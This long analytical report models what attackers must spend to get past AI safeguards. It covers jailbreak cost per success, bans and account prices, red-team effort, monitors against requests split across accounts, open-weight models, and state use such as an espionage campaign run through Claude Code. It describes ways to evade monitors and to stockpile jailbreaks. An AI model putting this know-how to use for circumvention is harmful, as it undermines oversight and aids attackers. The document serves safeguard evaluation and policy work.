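Cyber tasks suit this kind of measurement because software can confirm a success. AISI gave models a set of capture-the-flag tasks, which require breaking into a test system and retrieving hidden text. McFadyen and colleagues analysed data from 71 tasks and ten models, from OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Each model attempted each task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The software reported each success to the model but gave no hints about partial progress.

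AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier analysis with the security company Irregular, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 50% would take around 650 million tokens, thirteen times the budget needed for 30%.

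The pattern may not continue that far, although all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four AI agents (models that work through tasks in many steps) on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every agent kept improving, but returns eventually fell below the logarithmic rule, with each tenfold increase in budget adding less than the one before.

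Runs within these budgets cost little. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs, which were limited to 1,000 steps, cost less than $1 on average for easier tasks, up to $20 for most harder ones and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Even the $10 attacker could therefore afford one average AISI run, and the $1,000 attacker a hundred.

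Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time, the cost per success is $200. An attacker with $10 has a 5% chance of success, while one with $1,000 can make 100 runs and, if the runs are independent, is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. An attacker with $100,000 is only slightly more likely to succeed at that task, but could expect about 500 successes against similar targets.

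The cost per success also depends on run length. It is high for very short runs because they rarely succeed, while very long runs waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success was lowest at lengths in between. An attacker who knows roughly which length is cheapest can save money by starting a new run instead of extending a failing one.

Longer tasks need more computing. AISI compared how many tokens models used with the time a skilled person would need, across 78 of its cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. A minute of human work takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions, though individual tasks vary widely. At $10 for 50 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $200, and AISI's most expensive runs suggest the cost could be several times that. Using a model to do a week of expert work might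 therefore cost a few thousand dollars, which is more than RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 but probably within its OC2 budget of $10,000.

AISI also tested whole attacks on simulated company networks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per run, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, stopped improving well short of the end even with extra spending on tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to the model's limited ability.

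The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model started inside them, so a real attack would probably cost more and fail more often. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, and developers have released several stronger models since these tests. The same budget may therefore achieve considerably more today, at least for someone who can get the model to cooperate.

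### Paying for access and paying for capability

AISI's cyber curves measure what a model can do once it is working on a task, whereas repeated sampling against a safeguard only gets the model to cooperate. An attacker who pays for that cooperation can get at most what an unguarded model would have provided with the same amount of computing. The attacker can then spend more on capability by having the model work longer or make more attempts at the task itself.

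Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that capability will increasingly depend on how much users can spend. When extra computing improves a model's answers, richer users can buy better ones and concentrate their spending on the few tasks where quality matters most. Ord notes that this could increase some misuse risks, because an attacker seeking information about a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few excellent answers.

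Money spent on getting past safeguards can't be spent on the work itself. An attacker with $1,000 could spend it all on trying to get past the strong safeguard described earlier, with a 1% chance of success and nothing left to pay for the work. With an open-weight model, the same attacker can remove the safeguards cheaply and spend nearly all the money on computing. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI estimate that these models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. For many attackers, that lag may be a smaller disadvantage than the expense of getting past a strong safeguard.

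A jailbreak can also make the model less capable, so an attacker who pays for access may get a much weaker model than the one on sale. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it scored 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other, which is not much better than guessing. They warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

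Long tasks give safeguards more opportunities to intervene. With repeated sampling, the attacker needs only one success among many attempts, but an agent carrying out an attack has to get through hundreds of steps, any of which a classifier might block. If the classifier blocks each step independently with a probability of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of finishing without a block. A block adds little expense if the agent can retry the step, but if it ends the run, the attacker has to pay for the earlier steps again.

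## Which safeguards limit what money can buy?

The budget comparison in the previous section assumed that nobody bans the attacker's accounts. Developers do ban accounts, and they have other ways to make an attacker's money go less far. Their safeguards differ in what they change:

- Refusal training and classifiers lower the chance that any one attempt succeeds.
- Rate limits and bans reduce the number of attempts an account can make.
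- Identity checks raise the price of opening another account.
- Bounties and fast patching shorten the life of a working jailbreak.

If each attempt is less likely to succeed, an attacker can pay for more attempts. Bans make the extra attempts more expensive because the attacker also needs more accounts.

### The chance of success before a ban

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and, independently, triggers a ban with probability *d*. Call the chance of getting at least one success from an account *S*. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it neither succeeds nor triggers a ban, and the attacker is back at the start. Therefore:

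S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) × S

Solving for *S* gives:

S = p / (p + d − pd)

If the safeguard fails once in a thousand attempts (*p* = 0.001) and each attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban (*d* = 0.05), *S* is about 2%. The attacker needs about 51 accounts on average, and each lasts about 20 attempts. A developer who bans every account after its twentieth harmful request gets almost the same result, since 1 − 0.999^20 is also about 2%.

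With bans, the attacker still needs 1,000 attempts on average, which still cost $100 at 10 cents each. But the attacker spends only about $2 on attempts per account, so accounts become the larger expense once each costs more than that. The table shows the chance of at least one success for the budgets of RAND's three lowest tiers, at invented account prices.

| Price per account | OC1 ($1,000) | OC2 ($10,000) | OC3 ($1 million) |
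|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| $10 | 81% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| $100 | 16% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| $500 | 2% | 31% | over 99.9% |

If each account costs $100, bans stop most amateurs but few professionals. Even at $500 per account, they do nothing to stop a criminal syndicate, and the novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, who has $30,000, would still have a 69% chance of success. Bans therefore need to be combined with a stronger safeguard. If that safeguard failed only once in ten thousand attempts, an attacker would need about 501 accounts on average. At $100 per account, the OC2 attacker's chance of success would then fall from 86% to 18%.

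When *d* is much larger than *p*, *S* is close to *p*/*d*, so catching attackers twice as often helps about as much as halving the model's failure rate. If the safeguard is weak, attackers usually succeed before they are banned. With *p* = 0.1 and the same 5% risk of a ban, a single account succeeds 69% of the time.

Treating *d* as constant is a simplification. A monitor that counts refusals becomes more likely to flag the attacker with each refused attempt, which helps the developer. But wording that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, and a ban after a successful attempt comes too late to stop an attacker who wants only one answer.

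Rate limits alone are less effective. With a limit of 50 attempts a day, 1,000 attempts take 20 days on one account or one day on 20 accounts. An attacker can either wait or buy more accounts, so the effect of a rate limit also depends on what an account costs.

### What an account costs

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) divides up the cost of vote-rigging in much the same way. It studies Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes. An attacker pays a roughly fixed cost for preparation, plus a price per account and a price per action. The paper recommends authentication as the most effective way to raise the price per account. Each new account then costs at least as much as the email address, phone number or social media profile behind it. Honest users often pay nothing because they already have these.

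Identity checks work best against people acting alone. Someone who has to use their own passport has only one account and, using the numbers above, a 2% chance of success, however much money they have. They also risk prosecution. Buying false identities takes criminal contacts as well as money, so a strict check partly restores the skill barrier that automated attacks remove. It does much less against organised criminals, and some states already run large networks of false accounts.

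Developers can also treat accounts differently according to how much they know about the user. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests restricting new anonymous accounts, lifting the restrictions for business customers, and revoking access for people who try to jailbreak the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar policy for GPT-6 Astra. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and monitoring systems look at more context.

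Under such a policy, an attacker needs an account that the developer trusts, which takes longer to establish than a new account. But the attacker could steal a trusted account, and an insider at a legitimate company may already have one.

### How long a jailbreak stays useful

The value of a universal jailbreak depends on how long it works. Suppose one costs $14,000 to find, the minimum that FAR.AI estimated for the two strongest models it tested. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, experts judge that a novice planning a biological attack could not benefit from more than three answers a day. The novice would get 90 useful answers at about $156 each if the jailbreak works for 30 days, but only three at about $4,700 each if the developer fixes the vulnerability after one day.

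Fast patching helps less against an attacker who can use many answers at once. An attacker who uses a program to ask 10,000 questions on the first day pays only $1.40 per question, so a patch that takes 24 hours may come too late to stop a large automated cyber attack.

The developer also has to learn about the jailbreak before fixing it. Bounties help by giving people who find jailbreaks a legal buyer. OpenAI has a rapid-response team that works around the clock on new findings. It also retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, according to the model's system card. An attacker who finds a jailbreak and keeps it private may still be able to use it for months. The UK AI Security Institute points out that developers cannot patch jailbreaks in open-weight models at all, because they no longer host the models.

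### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

The institute has the best-known measurements of how hard safeguards are to break. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but in tests of biological misuse, the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. A publicly known attack worked on the first system, but the experts needed a new attack for the second.

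The institute found much less progress elsewhere. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different providers took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An attacker who can choose between providers faces the weakest safeguards among models good enough for the task.

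These gaps mostly reflect how much each company has invested in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Davies calls hours of expert work a rough metric and says that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defences improved. In February 2026, AISI reported that automation had since lowered the human effort needed to find universal jailbreaks, even in the best-defended systems.

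Companies' own tests in 2026 show large improvements. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attackers succeeded in 5.4% of tests against Claude Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. The attackers had 400 turns to complete an offensive cyber task and could go back and try again when blocked. Anthropic said most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. In a public bounty programme, about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work produced two jailbreaks that worked only for specific tasks and no universal jailbreak.

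OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. If *p* fell by the same factor for a real attack with a low chance of success, the attacker would need almost five times as many accounts. But OpenAI chose the jailbreaks in the test, so the test may not resemble such an attack.

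Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September. Outside testers at AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The companies' figures come from different tests, so they are better for tracking each company's progress than for comparing companies.

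### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

The figure of seven hours of expert work is not enough to tell how much misuse is prevented, so Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case to connect the two. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to help with an attack from those based on measures that control what users can get from it. Clymer and colleagues start from a model that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so their argument depends entirely on such control measures.

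Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one path to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order, and the developer records how many answers each person gets over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model would give). The red-teamers may use other AI models and a cash budget, and they learn each answer's score. A real novice would face harder conditions, so the test should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

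The developer tests bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies red-team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for replacing the account. To set this penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

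The developer then uses these times to work out how far the safeguards delay a novice:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here *r* is the number of requests answered so far, *Q* is the number a novice would make per day with an unguarded assistant, and *E(r)* is the number of days needed to get past the safeguards for all *r* requests. Under this formula, the novice reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but *E(r)* days later.

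Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan needs 60 answers and a novice can use three a day. The plan takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If the red team needs an extra day to get each answer from the guarded one, the plan takes 80 days. If 50% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 80, the safeguards reduce the number who finish by a factor of ten. A universal jailbreak that takes five days to find would shorten the plan to 25 days and remove most of this protection.

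Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards, to see how quickly the developer must react. With their illustrative parameters, annual risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans. The developer's promise to correct the problem within one month was therefore fast enough.

### The weakest assumptions

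Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model of uplift. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. For repeated-sampling attacks, the most doubtful assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. A script uses money and almost none of a novice's time, so the hours a red team spends working by hand will greatly overstate the delay. Giving the red team a budget and AI tools solves this problem only if its members automate their attacks.

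The model also assumes that attempts at harm are independent and that their number per year stays fixed even after someone releases a jailbreak. It doesn't cover how a jailbreak posted online could help many attackers at once and attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

A red team may also be too small to find rare jailbreaks. If one person in ten thousand would quickly think of a jailbreak, a team of twenty will probably miss it, but a popular product will soon reach someone who finds it. Clymer and colleagues respond by continuing the tests after release, opening them to the public through a bounty programme, and letting testers look for jailbreaks online. These measures help the developer react quickly, but they do not make the pre-release estimate reliable.

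Finally, the case covers novices on a single path to harm and relies on expert judgement to rule out other serious risks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is difficult to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm. The approach suits the lower actor tiers much better than the higher ones, because a skilled team may need only a few missing answers, and a delay per answer long enough to defeat a novice might hardly affect the team.

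### Containing misuse without a robust model

A long plan also gives the developer many chances to catch the attacker. This leads to a more optimistic argument that monitoring and bans could contain misuse even if the model remains easy to jailbreak.

Suppose a biological attack requires 100 harmful answers, and the developer ties every account to a verified identity. The attacker can jailbreak the model every time, but a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each request. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The developer can then ban the attacker and inform the police. Even a mediocre monitor can be enough, because the attacker has to escape detection every time.

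The odds are worse if many people try. With 200 attackers, the chance that at least one escapes is about 70%. The developer would have to treat the first few cases as a warning and then tighten monitoring or cut off access to the dangerous capability.

For common kinds of cybercrime, monitoring might be even less reliable and still work. Much of the damage comes from the volume of attacks, so a few undetected requests add little. An exploit for a widely used system is more dangerous, since a single undetected answer may be enough.

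The 99.4% figure also depends on each request having an independent chance of detection. An attacker who finds wording that the monitor consistently misses could make all 100 requests unnoticed. The monitor may also be unable to detect a harmful plan if the attacker divides it into questions that are harmless on their own.

### Harm split across innocent-looking requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much it helps attackers to split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biosecurity questions that strong models tended to refuse and weak models tended to get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly when asked directly. The figure rose to 50.6% when a weak model without safeguards split up each question and combined GPT-5's replies. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses,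 but the difference is still large.

Monitors that read one request at a time were poor at detecting the divided questions. A standard safety classifier had an AUC of 0.60 on these questions, rising to 0.76 after training on examples of the attack. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

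Keeping a record for each user worked better. The monitor saved up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and judged them together. With the larger of two models as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But attackers could still cause many more false alarms by hiding harmful requests among a large number of harmless ones.

More recent monitors detect split-up harm well within a single conversation but often flag it at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.95 on harm split across requests. But every monitor did poorly when it got credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment the agent carried out the harmful goal.

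A late flag can still stop the rest of a plan that needs 50 more answers, but once an agent has sent stolen data to the attacker, nobody can get it back. Flagging too early is also a problem, because it may interrupt work that would have turned out to be legitimate.

### Monitoring across accounts

An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts so that no single user's record looks suspicious. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together. In simulations, they hid cyber attacks among harmless conversations and compared this system with a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time.

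| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |

An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so some attackers had made progress before being caught. The monitor's advantage also narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. A major provider presumably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the monitor would probably do worse in practice than in these simulations.

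The red-team exercise is more encouraging about detecting repeated-sampling attacks. Over two months, six people with full knowledge of the monitor made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of it, using 1,159 user identities. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because the testers reused variants of the same attack after switching accounts. Repeated sampling should leave similar traces, since every attempt is a variant of the same request.

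If monitoring can link accounts in this way, bans become much more expensive for the attacker. If a ban on one account also closes nine others belonging to the same person, the attacker may lose up to ten accounts per ban, which could raise the cost of accounts as much as tenfold. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say determined attackers can still hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if attackers can keep retrying through accounts the service cannot link, no monitor that relies only on what the service can see can both reliably stop attacks split into parts and keep false alarms low. An effective defence therefore also needs a measure such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new identity.

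### The cost to everyone else

Even a low false alarm rate affects many people when harmful requests are rare. The monitor in the table refused about 1.5% of harmless conversations in the larger simulation. If one conversation in a million belonged to an attack, the monitor would refuse roughly 15,000 harmless conversations, mostly from ordinary customers, for every harmful one. Human reviewers could not read all the refused conversations.

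A harmless user's risk of being wrongly banned grows with use, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If a system wrongly bans an account once in 10,000 harmless requests, someone who makes 1,000 requests has a 9.5% chance of losing their account. This is a good reason to begin with a warning or a temporary suspension, as Clymer and colleagues propose, although doing so also gives attackers more attempts.

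OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intends them to cause eventually. It warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic likewise chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, though it says the classifiers block fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch.

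Anthropic passes flagged requests to a weaker model, which reduces the harm from a false alarm because a legitimate user still gets an answer. An attacker whose request is flagged gets only what the weaker model can provide. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers detect cyber tasks so effectively that its test results are similar to those of Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over.

If the system shows users when it has intervened, attackers can learn which requests get through. Hiding the intervention would make this harder, but honest users then couldn't tell why an answer was poor. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic planned to alter some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling the user, but abandoned the plan within 48 hours after a strongly negative reaction.

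Monitoring across requests also reduces privacy. A developer must store conversations long enough to compare them, and a monitor that works across accounts compares each person's requests with strangers' requests. Identity checks add a database that links names to conversations, which would be valuable to thieves and governments. The checks also exclude people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

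These burdens are easier to justify for a few dangerous capabilities than for everyday use. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser biological safeguards than Fable 5.1, the version of the same underlying model offered to the general public. Someone who wants help with homework therefore doesn't need to be vetted.

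## Do model safeguards matter against states?

Bans, identity checks and patched classifiers affect only people who use the developer's own service, and a state can avoid that service. It can run an open-weight model on its own computers, train its own model or steal a developer's weights. If it still wants to use the service, it can buy accounts in bulk. The argument that safeguards matter little against states depends on how good these alternatives are.

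Stolen weights would give a state the full model without classifiers or monitoring, and RAND is not sure that even its highest security level would stop a top-priority state operation. But such an operation may take years, and by then newer models will have surpassed the stolen one. Few states can train a competitive model, but any state can run an open-weight one, so the case for safeguards against states depends mostly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

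### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. Z.ai released the stronger one, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. On 70 short cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

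Closed models improve faster in some months than in others, so the lag in months does not show how much capability a state gives up by using the older model. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautioned that GLM-5.2's results could not be used to predict whether later open-weight models would match those two.

In July, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a large gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models. On 41 exploit-building tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading US models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached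 step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive work.

The testers switched off the US models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker would have to get past those safeguards, so the practical advantage of using a US model is smaller than these scores suggest.

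Z.ai narrowed the gap within weeks by releasing GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published the analysis, but other testers also ranked the model highly. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the company's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the research group Epoch AI's estimate of how far GLM-5.3 lags.

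Closed models have since improved again. Kovacs (2026) reported in December, in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. A state that relies on open-weight models is therefore about half a year behind. That delay could matter a great deal against a well-defended target, but much less against an organisation that has not patched old vulnerabilities.

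### Why states use hosted models anyway

States have used commercial models despite these alternatives. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Guru and colleagues report that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Human operators set the strategy and made the most consequential decisions, while Claude carried out most of the operation.

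Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It spent about ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Refusal training had failed to stop the group from getting Claude to cooperate. Monitoring ended the group's access through those accounts, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

The group chose an American service when open-weight models were further behind than they are now. A state making the same choice today would gain less from the hosted model and would know that the developer might discover its targets and warn them. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privately run AI agents could transform the work of criminal and quasi-state groups, which would no longer have to send their requests through a company that might ban them.

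*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, cites reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. If those actors ran the model themselves, its developer could not have monitored or banned them.

Safeguards can still hinder a state that has good alternatives. The state can use the best hosted models and risk exposure, or work privately with models that are about six months older. More reliable misuse detection by the developer makes the hosted models less attractive.

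### Buying access in bulk

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

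That is roughly 670 exchanges per account. At $100 per account, one of the invented prices used earlier, the accounts would cost $2.4 million, about a quarter of the budget RAND assigns to an OC4 state operation. The accused are companies, and the accusations do not establish that the Chinese government directed them. But the accusations do suggest that an organisation with a few million dollars can get bulk access to a service that is officially closed to it.

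Having many accounts does not guarantee many harmful answers. Distillation requests can look like ordinary programming or research questions, which may be why the accounts stayed open for so long. Suppose a state instead bought 24,000 accounts for harmful requests and lost each one after 20 attempts, giving it 480,000 attempts in total. If the safeguard failed once in a million attempts, the state would have a 38% chance of at least one success. At 9 failures per million, the rate that paid testers achieved against two versions of Anthropic's classifiers, the chance would be about 99%. A monitor that linked the accounts could end the attack much earlier.

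Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and distillation being standard does not justify using fraudulent accounts to do it.

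Distillation may also help open-weight models catch up. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

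The results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 suggest that distillation has limits. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed so far behind on exploits. A developer can copy only what the stronger model produces, so a safeguard that blocks exploit work could leave a gap in the copy. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Better account checks might therefore slow the spread of a capability but could not stop a competent developer from building it independently.

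### Do attackers save their best jailbreaks?

GTG-1002 may also be a poor guide to what states can do, because capable attackers have a reason to hold back their best methods. Using a jailbreak gives the developer a chance to discover and fix it. If a much more capable model will arrive soon, the attacker may gain more by waiting to use the jailbreak.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, turns this into a simple model. An attacker who waits Δ months before using a jailbreak can expect the following value, compared with 1 for using it today:

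U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, where *h* is its half-life in months. The second is the value of using it successfully, which rises by one unit each time model capability doubles, and τ is the number of months a doubling takes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

Δ* = h / ln 2 − τ

If the result is negative, the attacker should act immediately. The post uses a doubling time of about 4.3 months, based on measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. At that rate, waiting is better only if the jailbreak's half-life exceeds about three months. If the half-life is a year, the attacker should wait 13 months. The jailbreak will then be slightly less likely than not to still work, but its expected value will have nearly doubled.

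No one knows how long an unused jailbreak keeps working. The post compares jailbreaks with secret software vulnerabilities, which had a median life of about five years in one study. But developers retrain models and classifiers far more often than most software companies redesign their products, and a jailbreak also has to work on later models, not just the current one.

The formula also leaves out what the attacker could do without the jailbreak. Suppose an open-weight model of equal capability always arrives *L* months after the closed one. After Δ months, the closed model is worth 1 + Δ/τ to the attacker and the open-weight model is worth 1 + (Δ − L)/τ. The jailbreak adds only the difference, L/τ, which stays the same however long the attacker waits. Since the jailbreak becomes less likely to work over time, a state with a good open-weight alternative does best to use the jailbreak immediately.

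Waiting to use a jailbreak can still make sense if its value rises in jumps as models improve. An intelligence service might save one for the first model that can break into a particular well-defended network, especially if an open-weight model with the same ability is six months away. It could also use weaker jailbreaks for routine work and keep the best in reserve.

The post's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Even so, developers should be cautious about treating a lack of detected state misuse as a sign that safeguards work. States might have failed to get past them, but they might also have switched to private models, avoided detection or decided to wait.

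### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Even if safeguards cannot keep a capability from states permanently, they may delay its misuse long enough for defenders to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). It runs from the point when a capability first appears in a leading model to the point when it becomes widely available. For a particular attacker, the length depends on the fastest route to the capability:

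B = min(J, O, D, T) − A

Here *A* is the date defenders get the capability. The other letters are the dates the attacker could get it by jailbreaking a hosted model (*J*), running an open-weight model (*O*), developing a model (*D*) or stealing one (*T*).

Suppose defenders get a model in January, an attacker can jailbreak it by April, and a comparable open-weight model arrives in July. The defenders' buffer is three months. A safeguard that the attacker cannot break extends it to at most six months, because the attacker can then switch to the open-weight model. If a state steals the weights in February, the buffer against that state is one month, however good the safeguards are.

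For example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 followed about four months later. The head start helped only where software makers fixed the vulnerabilities and users installed the fixes before attackers found the same vulnerabilities.

The rough estimates below apply the same reasoning to each of RAND's tiers, for a cyber capability that first appears in a closed model. The estimates for states are the least certain.

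| Attacker | Fastest likely route | Likely buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | A ready-made tool built on an open-weight model | About 6 months, plus the time until someone shares or sells the tool |
| Skilled professional or criminal gang (OC2 and OC3) | An open-weight model, or a jailbreak if the safeguards are weak | Up to about 6 months |
| Ordinary state operation (OC4) | A jailbreak, an open-weight model or early access to a domestic model | Weeks to about 6 months |
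| Top-priority state operation (OC5) | Stolen weights or a secret model | Possibly none |

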